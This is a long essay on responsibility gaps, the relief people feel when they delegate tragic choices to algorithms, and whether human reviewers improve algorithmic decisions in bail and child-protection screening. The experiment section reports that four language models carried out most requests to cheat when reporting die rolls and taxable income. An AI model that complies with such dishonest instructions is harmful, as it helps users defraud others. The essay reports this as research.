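Societies looked for ways to avoid tragic choices long before they had software. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how countries ration goods such as artificial kidneys. They distinguished deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who gets it. A society can leave the second decision to markets, officials, lotteries or juries, but each method sacrifices something people care about. A market favours the rich, a lottery ignores need, and an official may have to say openly why one patient should live instead of another. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought societies often switch methods when the faults of the current one become too obvious.

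They were interested in juries partly because a jury can reach a decision without giving reasons and then disband, so nobody has to defend a general rule about whose life matters more. An opaque ranking program could do something similar, but a jury is at least made up of people from the community who hear the particular case.

Calabresi and Bobbitt's distinction also points to a danger in relieving the people who choose recipients. If software quietly ranks everyone on a waiting list, the public may be less likely to ask why there are so few places. A government can't create more donor lungs by decision, but it can fund more home care. A minister who calls the ranking of home care applicants tragic may have caused the shortage by setting the budget.

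A lottery would also spare people the choice, with very little technology. Three sailors on a raft that can carry only two might draw lots, so that nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. Danaher accepts this when the claims are evenly balanced. But he thinks other cases, such as dividing money among hospitals with very different needs, call for someone or something to weigh the options. He's right that a lottery would be a poor way to divide the money. But someone then has to choose the weights, or choose how the system will learn them, so people still bear part of the burden.

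### Responsibility gaps

Danaher's proposal would deliberately leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the problem for machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004). If an ordinary machine injures someone, people can usually trace the fault to its designer, owner or operator. But a machine that learns may do something that none of them could predict or control. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

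His argument does not apply easily to fixed rules. The people who wrote Auckland's points table or the five-year limit on British liver scores may not have foreseen every result, but they chose the numbers, and anyone with the formula could test them. If nobody seems responsible for a points table, the more likely reason is that too many people helped write it, as with the OPTN's emergency change.

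The word "responsibility" also covers several things. A European Commission expert report on self-driving cars, which Danaher summarises, implies five separate gaps:

- Accountability: nobody gives a public account of the harm.
- Culpability: nobody deserves moral blame for it.
- Compensation: nobody pays for it.
- Obligation: nobody has the duty to prevent or reduce it.
- Virtue: nobody tries to develop the habit of taking responsibility for what machines do.

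These gaps need not occur together. A hospital could decide not to blame any surgeon for a death on the waiting list, yet still explain how it ranked the patient and pay compensation if the software was faulty. Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would compensate victims without making an individual liable. He most wants to remove the expectation that a person should take responsibility for making a tragic choice, and without that expectation, blaming someone afterwards is no longer justified either.

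Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create responsibility gaps. Danaher summarises the argument in two cases. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, then nobody is an appropriate target for blame and demanding it is a mistake. Tigard also suggests that it may make sense to hold some machines responsible in some ways.

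This argument would leave many victims unsatisfied. A patient's family may accept that no one deserves blame for what a program did and still ask why the hospital used a program that no one would answer for. They think someone should have accepted that obligation beforehand. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the debate to older disagreements about how much attitudes such as resentment should count in a theory of responsibility, which may be why neither side finds the other's answer convincing.

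Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took a more practical approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asking what would keep people in control of autonomous weapons and therefore responsible for them. They proposed two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study about decision-support software for physicians, notes that someone also has to establish whose reasons count. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that putting a person nearby guarantees neither condition, particularly if the system works far faster than people can follow.

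The American lung score at first partly failed both conditions. It did not track the reasons for protecting type O patients, and tracing was incomplete because the committee understood the score's purpose but not how it would affect those patients. Both improved after people looked at the results.

In the father's case, it is harder to meet the conditions and still relieve his daughter of the burden. A chatbot might respond to his wish to stay at home if she mentioned it. But its developers know nothing about him, so she is probably the only person who could have the moral understanding that tracing requires. To have it, she would need to think about what he would lose in care home B, which is what she hoped to avoid.

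### A defence that does not depend on distress

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, give a different reason to welcome some of these gaps. They imagine a law that gives money to poor applicants, where either officials or an AI system could decide who qualifies. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so some applicants will wrongly go without money either way. But if officials decide, some officials will also be responsible for wronging those applicants, whereas no official will be a wrongdoer if the system decides. Munch and colleagues think this is a pro tanto reason to prefer the system, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it.

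Being responsible for a wrong can be bad for someone because of what follows, such as guilt or losing a job. Munch and colleagues think it can also be bad in itself. Suppose your daughter Anna and another woman, Dora, are in hospital after a fight, and one of them attacked the other without justification. You would hope Anna wasn't the attacker, even if they had the same injuries and nobody would ever find out who started it.

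Unlike Danaher's argument, this one covers ordinary choices and people who feel no guilt. In another example, two racists in a personnel department reject Black applicants. One enjoys it and the other barely thinks about it. Munch and colleagues say that replacing them with software would benefit the racists as well as the applicants, because the racists would stop doing wrong.

Delegation may relieve officials of a burden, but that is hardly the main reason to replace them. The argument also depends mostly on the assumption that the official and the machine make the same mistakes, which an institution could rarely know in advance. And an official who carefully applies the law to misleading documents may not have done anything wrong, so she would have less of a burden to be relieved of. The applicant, meanwhile, loses a person who could explain the refusal and correct it. That loss seems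 more important than the benefit to the official, at least when the applicant needs the money for rent.

Munch and colleagues consider the objection that machines also deprive people of the chance to do right. They reply that avoiding wrong can matter more. Suppose each correct decision on a job application counted for +10 and each wrong one for −10. An official who handled two applications correctly would score +20, and so would one who handled three correctly and rejected a fourth out of racial prejudice. Yet most people would rather be the first official. The example works partly because racism is such a serious wrong. If the second official had instead made an honest mistake, it would be much less obvious that someone should prefer to be the first.

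Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, is more sceptical of blame in general, arguing that the ways people ordinarily blame each other are badly flawed and harmful. On this view, responsibility gaps are less of a threat than people suppose, and it matters more how well moral decisions are made and which people and agendas are behind the AI. That is a reason to worry less about whether an exhausted nurse feels guilty and to look harder at the organisation that bought the software.

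### When relief becomes evasion

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget among different treatments are as responsible for a disastrous result as if they had divided it themselves, because they chose to settle the matter by delegating. Danaher agrees that people can be responsible for delegating, but not that they keep all the responsibility for the outcome. He says the farmers are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the boundary, and that they went to her to be separated from that decision. He also argues that no one should bear responsibility for the outcome of a truly tragic choice.

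If that last claim is right, the managers don't need a machine to escape blame, because people could simply stop blaming them for putting cancer drugs ahead of hip replacements, or the other way round. Danaher answers that the habit of blame is hard to break and that machines might help break it. That prediction may be right, but people might just as easily blame the nearest employee. Danaher himself cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the user of an automated system takes the blame for something its makers controlled.

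The managers can accept a machine's allocation without guilt, but delegation still requires them to monitor who goes without treatment, explain the decision and withdraw the machine if necessary. If they stop doing those things because the choice was tragic, they have abdicated their responsibility. Although a tragic choice may have no right answer, people can still discover errors in how the software made it, such as double-counted patients or a lost column of data.

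Organisations also have an interest in calling choices tragic. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term agency laundering for obscuring one's moral responsibility by getting a technology to act and letting it stop others from demanding an account. One of their examples, as Danaher retells it, is Facebook's response after its algorithms had made it possible to target antisemitic advertisements. The company promised changes but denied responsibility, citing the system's complexity. The case involved no tragic choice. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes an open discussion, before anyone delegates, about whether the choice really is tragic and whether the benefits justify the loss of human agency. An outside body would need to take part, because a company that profits from the answer should not decide it alone.

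Building an automated system can also add to the burden of choosing, because it often makes trade-offs more visible. A judge can avoid noticing that two definitions of fairness conflict, but a programmer who has to write down a formula may not be able to. Danaher accepts that automation can add to this burden, but replies that designers can make a system deliberately opaque, so that it gives an answer without showing how it balanced the values.

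For public decisions this is bad advice, because the same opacity would hide mistakes. The OPTN could help type O patients because people could find the number causing the problem and change it. Danaher's aim doesn't require so much secrecy. A surgeon can follow the published ranking without studying every weight, while a committee that has accepted the task handles the details and is accountable for them. The committee still has a burden, but its members can share it, and they don't meet the patients whose places they have just given away.

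### Honesty under different kinds of instruction

Whether delegation leads to evasion is partly an empirical question. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people could earn more by cheating. In the first main study, 597 American participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so someone who always reported a six would earn 60 cents instead of 35.

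Köbis and colleagues had some participants report the rolls themselves and required others to leave the reporting to a simple program. Of those who had to delegate, some wrote a rule for each possible roll, some chose one of three sets of examples for training the program, and some turned a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The proportion who acted honestly was nearly the same in both studies.

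| Method of reporting | Honest participants |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Writing a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Choosing training examples | about 50% |
| Setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of explicitly telling a machine to cheat. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly deny that she is cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The dial result calls for some caution because only one of the seven positions counted as honest, and a person might choose a nearby position without considering it cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they changed the dial's labels.

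The dial works much like a weight in an objective. A manager who would never write "discharge frail patients early" might be comfortable telling software to give more weight to free beds. This is speculation, because nobody tested hospital managers. Still, the experiment gives a reason to prefer explicit rules where people might benefit from vague ones, and so it counts against Danaher's suggestion that opacity is sometimes a virtue.

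In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and the researchers found no clear difference between instructions to people and to machines. A fourth study repeated the test with a task in which participants had to declare income they had earned, with a 35% "tax" going to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

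Danaher sees an advantage in machines feeling no distress. These results show a drawback, because a person who would feel bad about cheating may refuse to do it. Adding a line to the end of each user's instructions that explicitly forbade the models to misreport worked best, while general reminders about honesty often did little. The four models dated from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may respond differently, though GPT-4, the oldest, was also the easiest to influence.

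### Responsibility and blame in experiments

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide between themselves and a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment take much longer. Those who used ChatGPT gave away significantly less money. A control condition replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that participants would not see as an agent. Participants who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it.

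Generous people used ChatGPT more often than selfish ones, which makes it harder to argue that the AI just attracted those who had planned to keep the money. Tontrup and Sprigman's summary omits the number of participants and how much less they gave, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, the result is worrying for Danaher's view. Dividing $10 is not a tragic choice, and any relief people felt came at the recipient's expense.

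In the experiment closest to a real value conflict, participants could not gain personally. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers actually paid the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could delegate the decision to another participant or to an AI, depending on their group, but those who delegated would not learn the outcome.

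In the first study, with 800 mostly student participants in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when the option was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In a second study, with 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, 27.8% delegated when the option was an AI and 18.3% when it was a person. People who found the decision very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate as those who found it very easy (41.0% against 16.8% in the second study). These results fit Danaher's claim that people want relief from difficult moral choices, though most participants still decided for themselves.

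It also suggests that people don't prefer machines mainly out of kindness towards human delegates. Hüholt and Szech told participants that the decision the other person had already made would apply, so delegating would put no extra burden on that person. The results were similar in a further test where they stated this even more plainly.

Hüholt and Szech think people partly talk themselves into trusting the AI. In the groups that could delegate to it, participants rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. No such difference appeared in the groups with a human delegate. The gap is small, and both averages are below the middle of the scale. When the first study asked delegators for their reasons, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who chose a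 human, about 4% said the delegate would decide better and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility, but that group had only about 27 people. The stated reasons could be sincere, or they could be the excuses Hüholt and Szech suspect.

In the second study, people who delegated felt an average of 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale, and the reduction was 0.24 points larger when they delegated to an AI. This doesn't prove that delegating caused the relief, since people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. Other people's reactions may make delegating more tempting. In earlier experiments that Hüholt and Szech review, Feier and colleagues (2021) found that observers punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome when the decision-makers had delegated to a machine instead of a person. Dong and Bocian (2024) found that people hold AI more responsible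 for misdeeds they commit themselves than for misdeeds someone else commits.

A person can also have a good reason to feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject every action, which they did in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed no matter what they chose.

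Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. People with only one action also didn't hold the developer more responsible, so the responsibility they no longer felt did not simply pass to the people who had built the system. These participants seem to have experienced a responsibility gap, but it would be odd to accuse them of evasion, because they were right that they had very little control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer meaningless choices to make supervisors feel responsible, and designers who did that would be evading responsibility.

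### From laboratory tasks to institutions

These experiments show that the way people delegate can affect both their honesty and their sense of responsibility. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in hospitals or government offices. The participants were mostly members of the public or students, playing for small amounts and without colleagues, professional rules or any prospect of an inquiry. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out social factors such as collusion, and that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than asking a person. An auditor who can read the instructions might deter a dishonest manager. But a manager also stands to gain far more than 25 cents and can shift the blame to many other people.

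The cheating tasks also had a right answer: report the truth. In a value conflict, a surgeon or an official can act in their own interest without lying, for example by favouring the treatment that makes the department's figures look good. That kind of evasion would be harder to detect than a misreported die roll, and none of these studies measured it.

They also don't establish that delegation gives lasting relief. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about their moral emotions afterwards and found no clear pattern. Hüholt and Szech measured responsibility within minutes, among people who knew they would never learn the outcome, whereas the daughter would see the outcome every time she visited her father. Relatives who decide for someone else can feel distress long afterwards. If her father is unhappy in care home B, she may feel worse for having let a chatbot choose it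 than if she had chosen it herself.

An institution could learn more by giving some teams a ranking system and comparing them with other teams over a year or two. It would need to measure the staff's distress, how often they noticed errors, and whether patients could get an explanation. If the staff were less distressed and still caught mistakes, that would be good evidence for Danaher's view. But they might be less distressed because they had stopped looking for mistakes, which would harm patients.

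## Whether a human reviewer improves the decision

Many institutions let software handle routine work and rely on a person to catch the cases it gets wrong, but staff who have stopped looking for mistakes make poor reviewers. To find out whether review helps, researchers need to compare the reviewed decisions with those the software would have made alone. Many studies instead compare workers who see the software's score with workers who don't. This comparison shows whether the score helps workers, but not whether their review improves on the software's own decisions.

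### The case for removing the reviewer

Governments often adopt algorithms because officials decide similar cases differently, and sometimes with prejudice. An official who can override the algorithm at will may reintroduce the same inconsistency and prejudice. Economists have tested this in American bail decisions, where a judge either releases a defendant before trial or keeps him in jail.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines whether an algorithm would have chosen which defendants to release better than New York City's judges did. Nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have skipped court if released, so the researchers used differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm takes the lenient judges'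 90, whose later conduct is on record, and picks the ten riskiest to detain. The researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released.

In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court.

The main criticism is that this counts only some of a judge's aims. She may care more about violent offences than missed hearings, or about racial inequality, or about a defendant who will lose his job if she detains him. Kleinberg and colleagues examined the first two and found that violent crime could fall too, and that the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. But court records contain little about jobs and children, so a judge who accepted slightly more risk to keep a family together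 would look as if she had predicted badly.

The 2018 study was about replacing judges, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who already received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 70% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70% it rated safest. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to release more people would do as well as the algorithm on this test. The judge therefore decides how many people to release, and the test measures only how well she chooses them.

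When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, raising misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance. The weaker judges overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who posed little risk. They also did worse than a second algorithm that predicted their own decisions, which suggests that much of what they added was random variation.

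Judges in that city are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, which partly answers the criticism of the earlier study. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they counted only violent offences. A peer-reviewed version has since appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and its abstract repeats the finding about the 90%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which were inputs to the algorithm. The weaker judges attached more importance to race and other demographic factors. A court that had to give every judge the same powers would reduce misconduct by abolishing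 overrides. A court that tracked the results of each judge's overrides could let the better judges keep overriding, but judges would surely object to being ranked.

Overrides can also be unfair. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely, and both patterns widened the racial gap.

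Few experiments have removed the human decision-maker altogether, but Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, did so at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly gave analysts a list of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the manager reduced the share of cases that analysts finished on time by 5 percentage points. Adding a suggested completion date raised that share by about 4 points. The managers were assigning work rather than reviewing an algorithm's choices, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewers, but it shows that human discretion can produce better results than a consistent rule.

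### Screening calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, provides better evidence for keeping a reviewer. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016 screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records about everyone named in the report. The first version estimated how likely a court was to remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely someone was to report the child again if it did not. The screener read the allegation and the records, reached a provisional view, and then saw a score from 1 to 20.

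For most families the tool only supplied a forecast, but a removal score of 18 or more led to an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to drop the case. That threshold is a value judgement about how much intrusion into family life a given risk justifies, so the county had automated part of that judgement as well as the prediction.

A software fault then created a natural experiment. The tool misread some families' records, often counting a real history as zero, so screeners saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and examined what screeners had done in 11,802 cases up to the end of 2017.

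Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated families whose true removal score was at least 18 at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen. When the tool wrongly marked a family for mandatory investigation, they investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all families with that mark. In the rest of the range, they were worse at spotting scores that were too high.

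So the screeners did not follow the tool blindly. But the study measured their decisions against the score the tool should have shown. It therefore shows that people can notice when software has lost part of a family's file, which is a valuable check, but not that they know better than software that is working properly. The investigations gave some independent support for the screeners' judgment. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

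### The dispute over racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. They found that workers had reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. In April 2022 the county sent them updated data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in their *Extended Analysis*, found that the main result held. GroupLens (2022), a research group, gives the new figures in a post with the same title as the original paper:

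| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50% | 43% | 7 points |

Workers told the researchers that the tool scored families too high when they had a long history with public services, which was more common among Black families. One said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with what was happening in the home today. Most had not set out to reduce racial gaps and thought the reduction was a side effect of reading the records in context.

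The table shows that if the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated many more families of both races than the workers did, and probably more than it had staff to visit. That higher overall rate may explain part of the larger racial gap, but not all of it, because the county would have investigated Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for the workers. A fairer test would have held the number of investigations fixed, as Angelova and colleagues did with release rates.

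In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never designed the tool to work without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 reports made between 2010 and September 2019. Before the tool, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, which is a reason for others to check the result, though the analysis uses the county's own records and a standard method.

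Earlier work by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which used data from a shorter period, found no significant effect on disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate is more convincing because their sample is larger, but it still depends on the assumption that disparities would have stayed the same without the tool.

The two sides' findings can both be true if people and the tool corrected different mistakes. One side found that people narrowed the racial gap the tool would have produced alone, and the other found that the tool narrowed the gap people had produced alone. The tool's effect was concentrated among high-risk families, where an investigation was the default. Screeners may previously have passed over some white children at high risk, while the tool overrated the risk in some Black families because of old records. A smaller gap is also not necessarily an improvement, since the county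 could close it by ignoring children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues address this by counting errors, treating a later removal from home as the sign that a child had needed an investigation. By that measure, the county missed fewer such children and investigated fewer families needlessly, in both racial groups.

### Trials and pooled experiments

Two randomised trials elsewhere also support giving workers a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm for some of 4,681 cases. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the pattern suggests that the score freed workers to concentrate on other important parts of an allegation. Access also narrowed racial gaps, though only about 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public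 Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. Baron and colleagues found no sign that racial disparities had widened.

These results are encouraging for the children. But neither trial included a group of cases that the algorithm decided alone, so neither shows whether the workers improved on its decisions. Nobody is likely to run a trial with such a group in child protection.

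*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 laboratory experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to hurt performance when the AI was better. Combinations did worse mainly in decision tasks and did relatively well when people used AI to create something, such as text.

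The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the systems in them are old, and few of the participants had training comparable to a screener's. But if the pattern holds, better software will make a typical reviewer less useful, except where she knows something the software doesn't.

Angelova and colleagues list several studies of professionals that fit this reading. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Many doctors who departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, did no better than chance at choosing which patients to make exceptions for. Yet when doctors and their close relatives are the patients, they follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they understand when a guideline does not fit.

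### What a reviewer needs

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as pilots have done when they stopped checking their instruments. She makes a commission error when she acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for instance by ordering an unnecessary invasive test for a patient. People can also trust software too little. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, some ignore it even when it is still more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

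According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' review of earlier work, complex tasks and time pressure both make people rely too much on software. Allegheny's screeners had time to open the records themselves. The fault affected the score but not the underlying files, so they could easily find evidence there that the score was wrong. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary from the same software has no independent way to catch such a fault.

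More information about the algorithm does not always help. The Allegheny tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a display of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but they also think screeners might have trusted the display and stopped reading the files. Secrecy can cause problems too. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which the county's screeners knew so little about the tool that they made a collective game of guessing how it worked. They also considered it unreliable. There is stronger evidence that facts about the case help. In a study that Angelova and colleagues cite, radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions did not make better decisions on average unless they also received contextual information.

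Reviewers also need the authority to change the result, which the Australian home-care assessors lack. In Allegheny, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a high-risk case, yet staff investigated only 66% of such cases, so reviewers can have real power to override even when they need approval to use it. Keeping a family under investigation needed no approval, however, and anyone designing such a rule ought to admit that it favours child safety over privacy.

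The personal risk of disagreeing with the software can matter as much as the formal authority to override it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change how much blame a judge risks. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while one who ignored it bears the blame alone. Institutions that want honest reviews could ask reviewers for reasons when they agree with the software as well as when they override it. Cockpit research suggests that making people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias.

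Skill is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The screeners in the Allegheny study had made decisions for years without a score and knew how to read raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started after 2016 would do as well. Practice alone isn't enough, since the good and bad judges in the bail study had similar experience. Before the tool arrived, Allegheny's screeners never heard what became of the families they had referred or turned away, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. An agency could fix that cheaply by sending screeners the outcomes. It could also include a few deliberately wrong scores in training cases to see who notices them.

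### Policies that rely on a reviewer

Many governments have made human review a condition of using algorithms without checking whether reviewers meet these requirements. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a restriction an agency might avoid by having someone click "approve". Others set a stricter standard, such as a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions based on facial recognition.

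Green finds that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also finds that if reviewers can't catch errors, requiring their review gives the public a false sense of security and lets an agency adopt a bad algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official who approved the result. For example, a mother who loses her benefits may get an apology from a clerk who had two minutes to read her file, while the faulty formula stays in use.

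The second finding matters more to the question of abdication because it explains how a reviewer can make an institution less responsible. The first is a little too sweeping, since Allegheny's screeners did catch many faulty scores and a tenth of the judges in the bail study improved on the algorithm. These exceptions still fit Green's remedy, which is to demand evidence about the particular reviewers and system.

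He proposes two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing. If the algorithm violates basic rights, is poorly suited to the decision or cannot be trusted, the agency should not use it, even with a reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must show that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. In the second stage, the agency would publish its case, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. The American lung-transplant network instead changed its score in 2026 before inviting comments.

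A small county might not have the money for the proper study this proposal requires, and might have no way to gather evidence without first using the software. A limited trial with an end date would be a sensible way around this. Green's rule also requires evidence that the new system works but requires none about the officials it might replace. If those officials are as erratic as the bail judges, delaying the system could also harm people. The public could reasonably ask the agency to publish error rates for both the officials and the software.

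### Dividing the cases

If reviewing every case adds little, a person might instead keep some cases and hand over the rest. But she often can't tell which ones to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this problem mathematically. The person sees some features of each case and the machine sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, which she must keep or hand over as a whole. She hands it over if she expects the machine to do better on average across it, and the machine then acts without review.

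In the model, every case x has one correct action, f*(x), and taking action a costs (a − f*(x))². Greenwood and colleagues use the example of software that books flights. Suppose half of a woman's trips are for business and half are personal, and the task is to set the most she should pay. Her employer's rules fix the figure at 300 for business trips, which she knows. For personal trips the right figure is 100 when fares are low and 200 when they are high, each half of the time. The machine can see the market but doesn't know which kind of trip it is booking. (The numbers are invented.)

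A designer who wants the most accurate machine overall would set it to a compromise of 200 when fares are low and 250 when they are high. Its average loss on personal trips is then 6,250. The woman can't see the market, but she would lose only 2,500 on those trips by choosing 150, so she books them herself, along with the business trips, and never uses the machine. A designer who ignores business trips can set the machine to 100 and 200 instead. It would then be much less accurate if used alone for every trip, but it is perfect for personal trips. She leaves those to the machine and books business trips herself, and the total loss falls to zero.

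The example shows why an agency should not choose software by its overall accuracy if people will use it for only some cases. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, given a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can find the best division of cases in every version of the problem, though they found efficient methods for several types. They also simulated a designer who repeatedly adjusts the machine to suit the cases people hand over. This did not always reach the best design, but it often came close.

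The categories also explain why some handovers are bad even though no one was careless. Two benefit claims may look identical to a clerk when one involves a hardship that no document records, so she will hand over both or neither. She can do better only by learning something that distinguishes them, perhaps by asking each claimant a question before deciding where to send the file.

But the model assumes that every case has a correct action. A hard choice has none, so the loss formula cannot be used to determine who should make it. In the case of the father who has fallen twice, the formula could help divide up the forecasting. For instance, software could estimate the risk of another fall while his daughter judges how well he manages his medicines. The formula cannot be used to determine how much safety he should give up to stay at home.

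### Good predictions and good value judgements

Most of the evidence about reviewers has the same limit. The bail studies measure missed hearings and arrests, and the Allegheny studies measure removals, services and racial gaps. They show whether a reviewer improves a forecast, or what happens to a group, but rarely whether she struck a better balance between safety and privacy in a particular family.

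Cheng and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool predicted the outcomes it was trained to predict better than workers did, but that the workers were aiming at different outcomes. A screener may want to know whether a child is safe tonight, while the tool estimates what will happen over two years. If she declines to investigate a family with a high score, the record doesn't show whether she made a worse prediction or made the same prediction and decided that a visit would do more harm than good. Even the measure of error that Rittenhouse and colleagues used depends on a value judgement, because it relies on removals, and investigators and courts decide what is bad enough to justify one.

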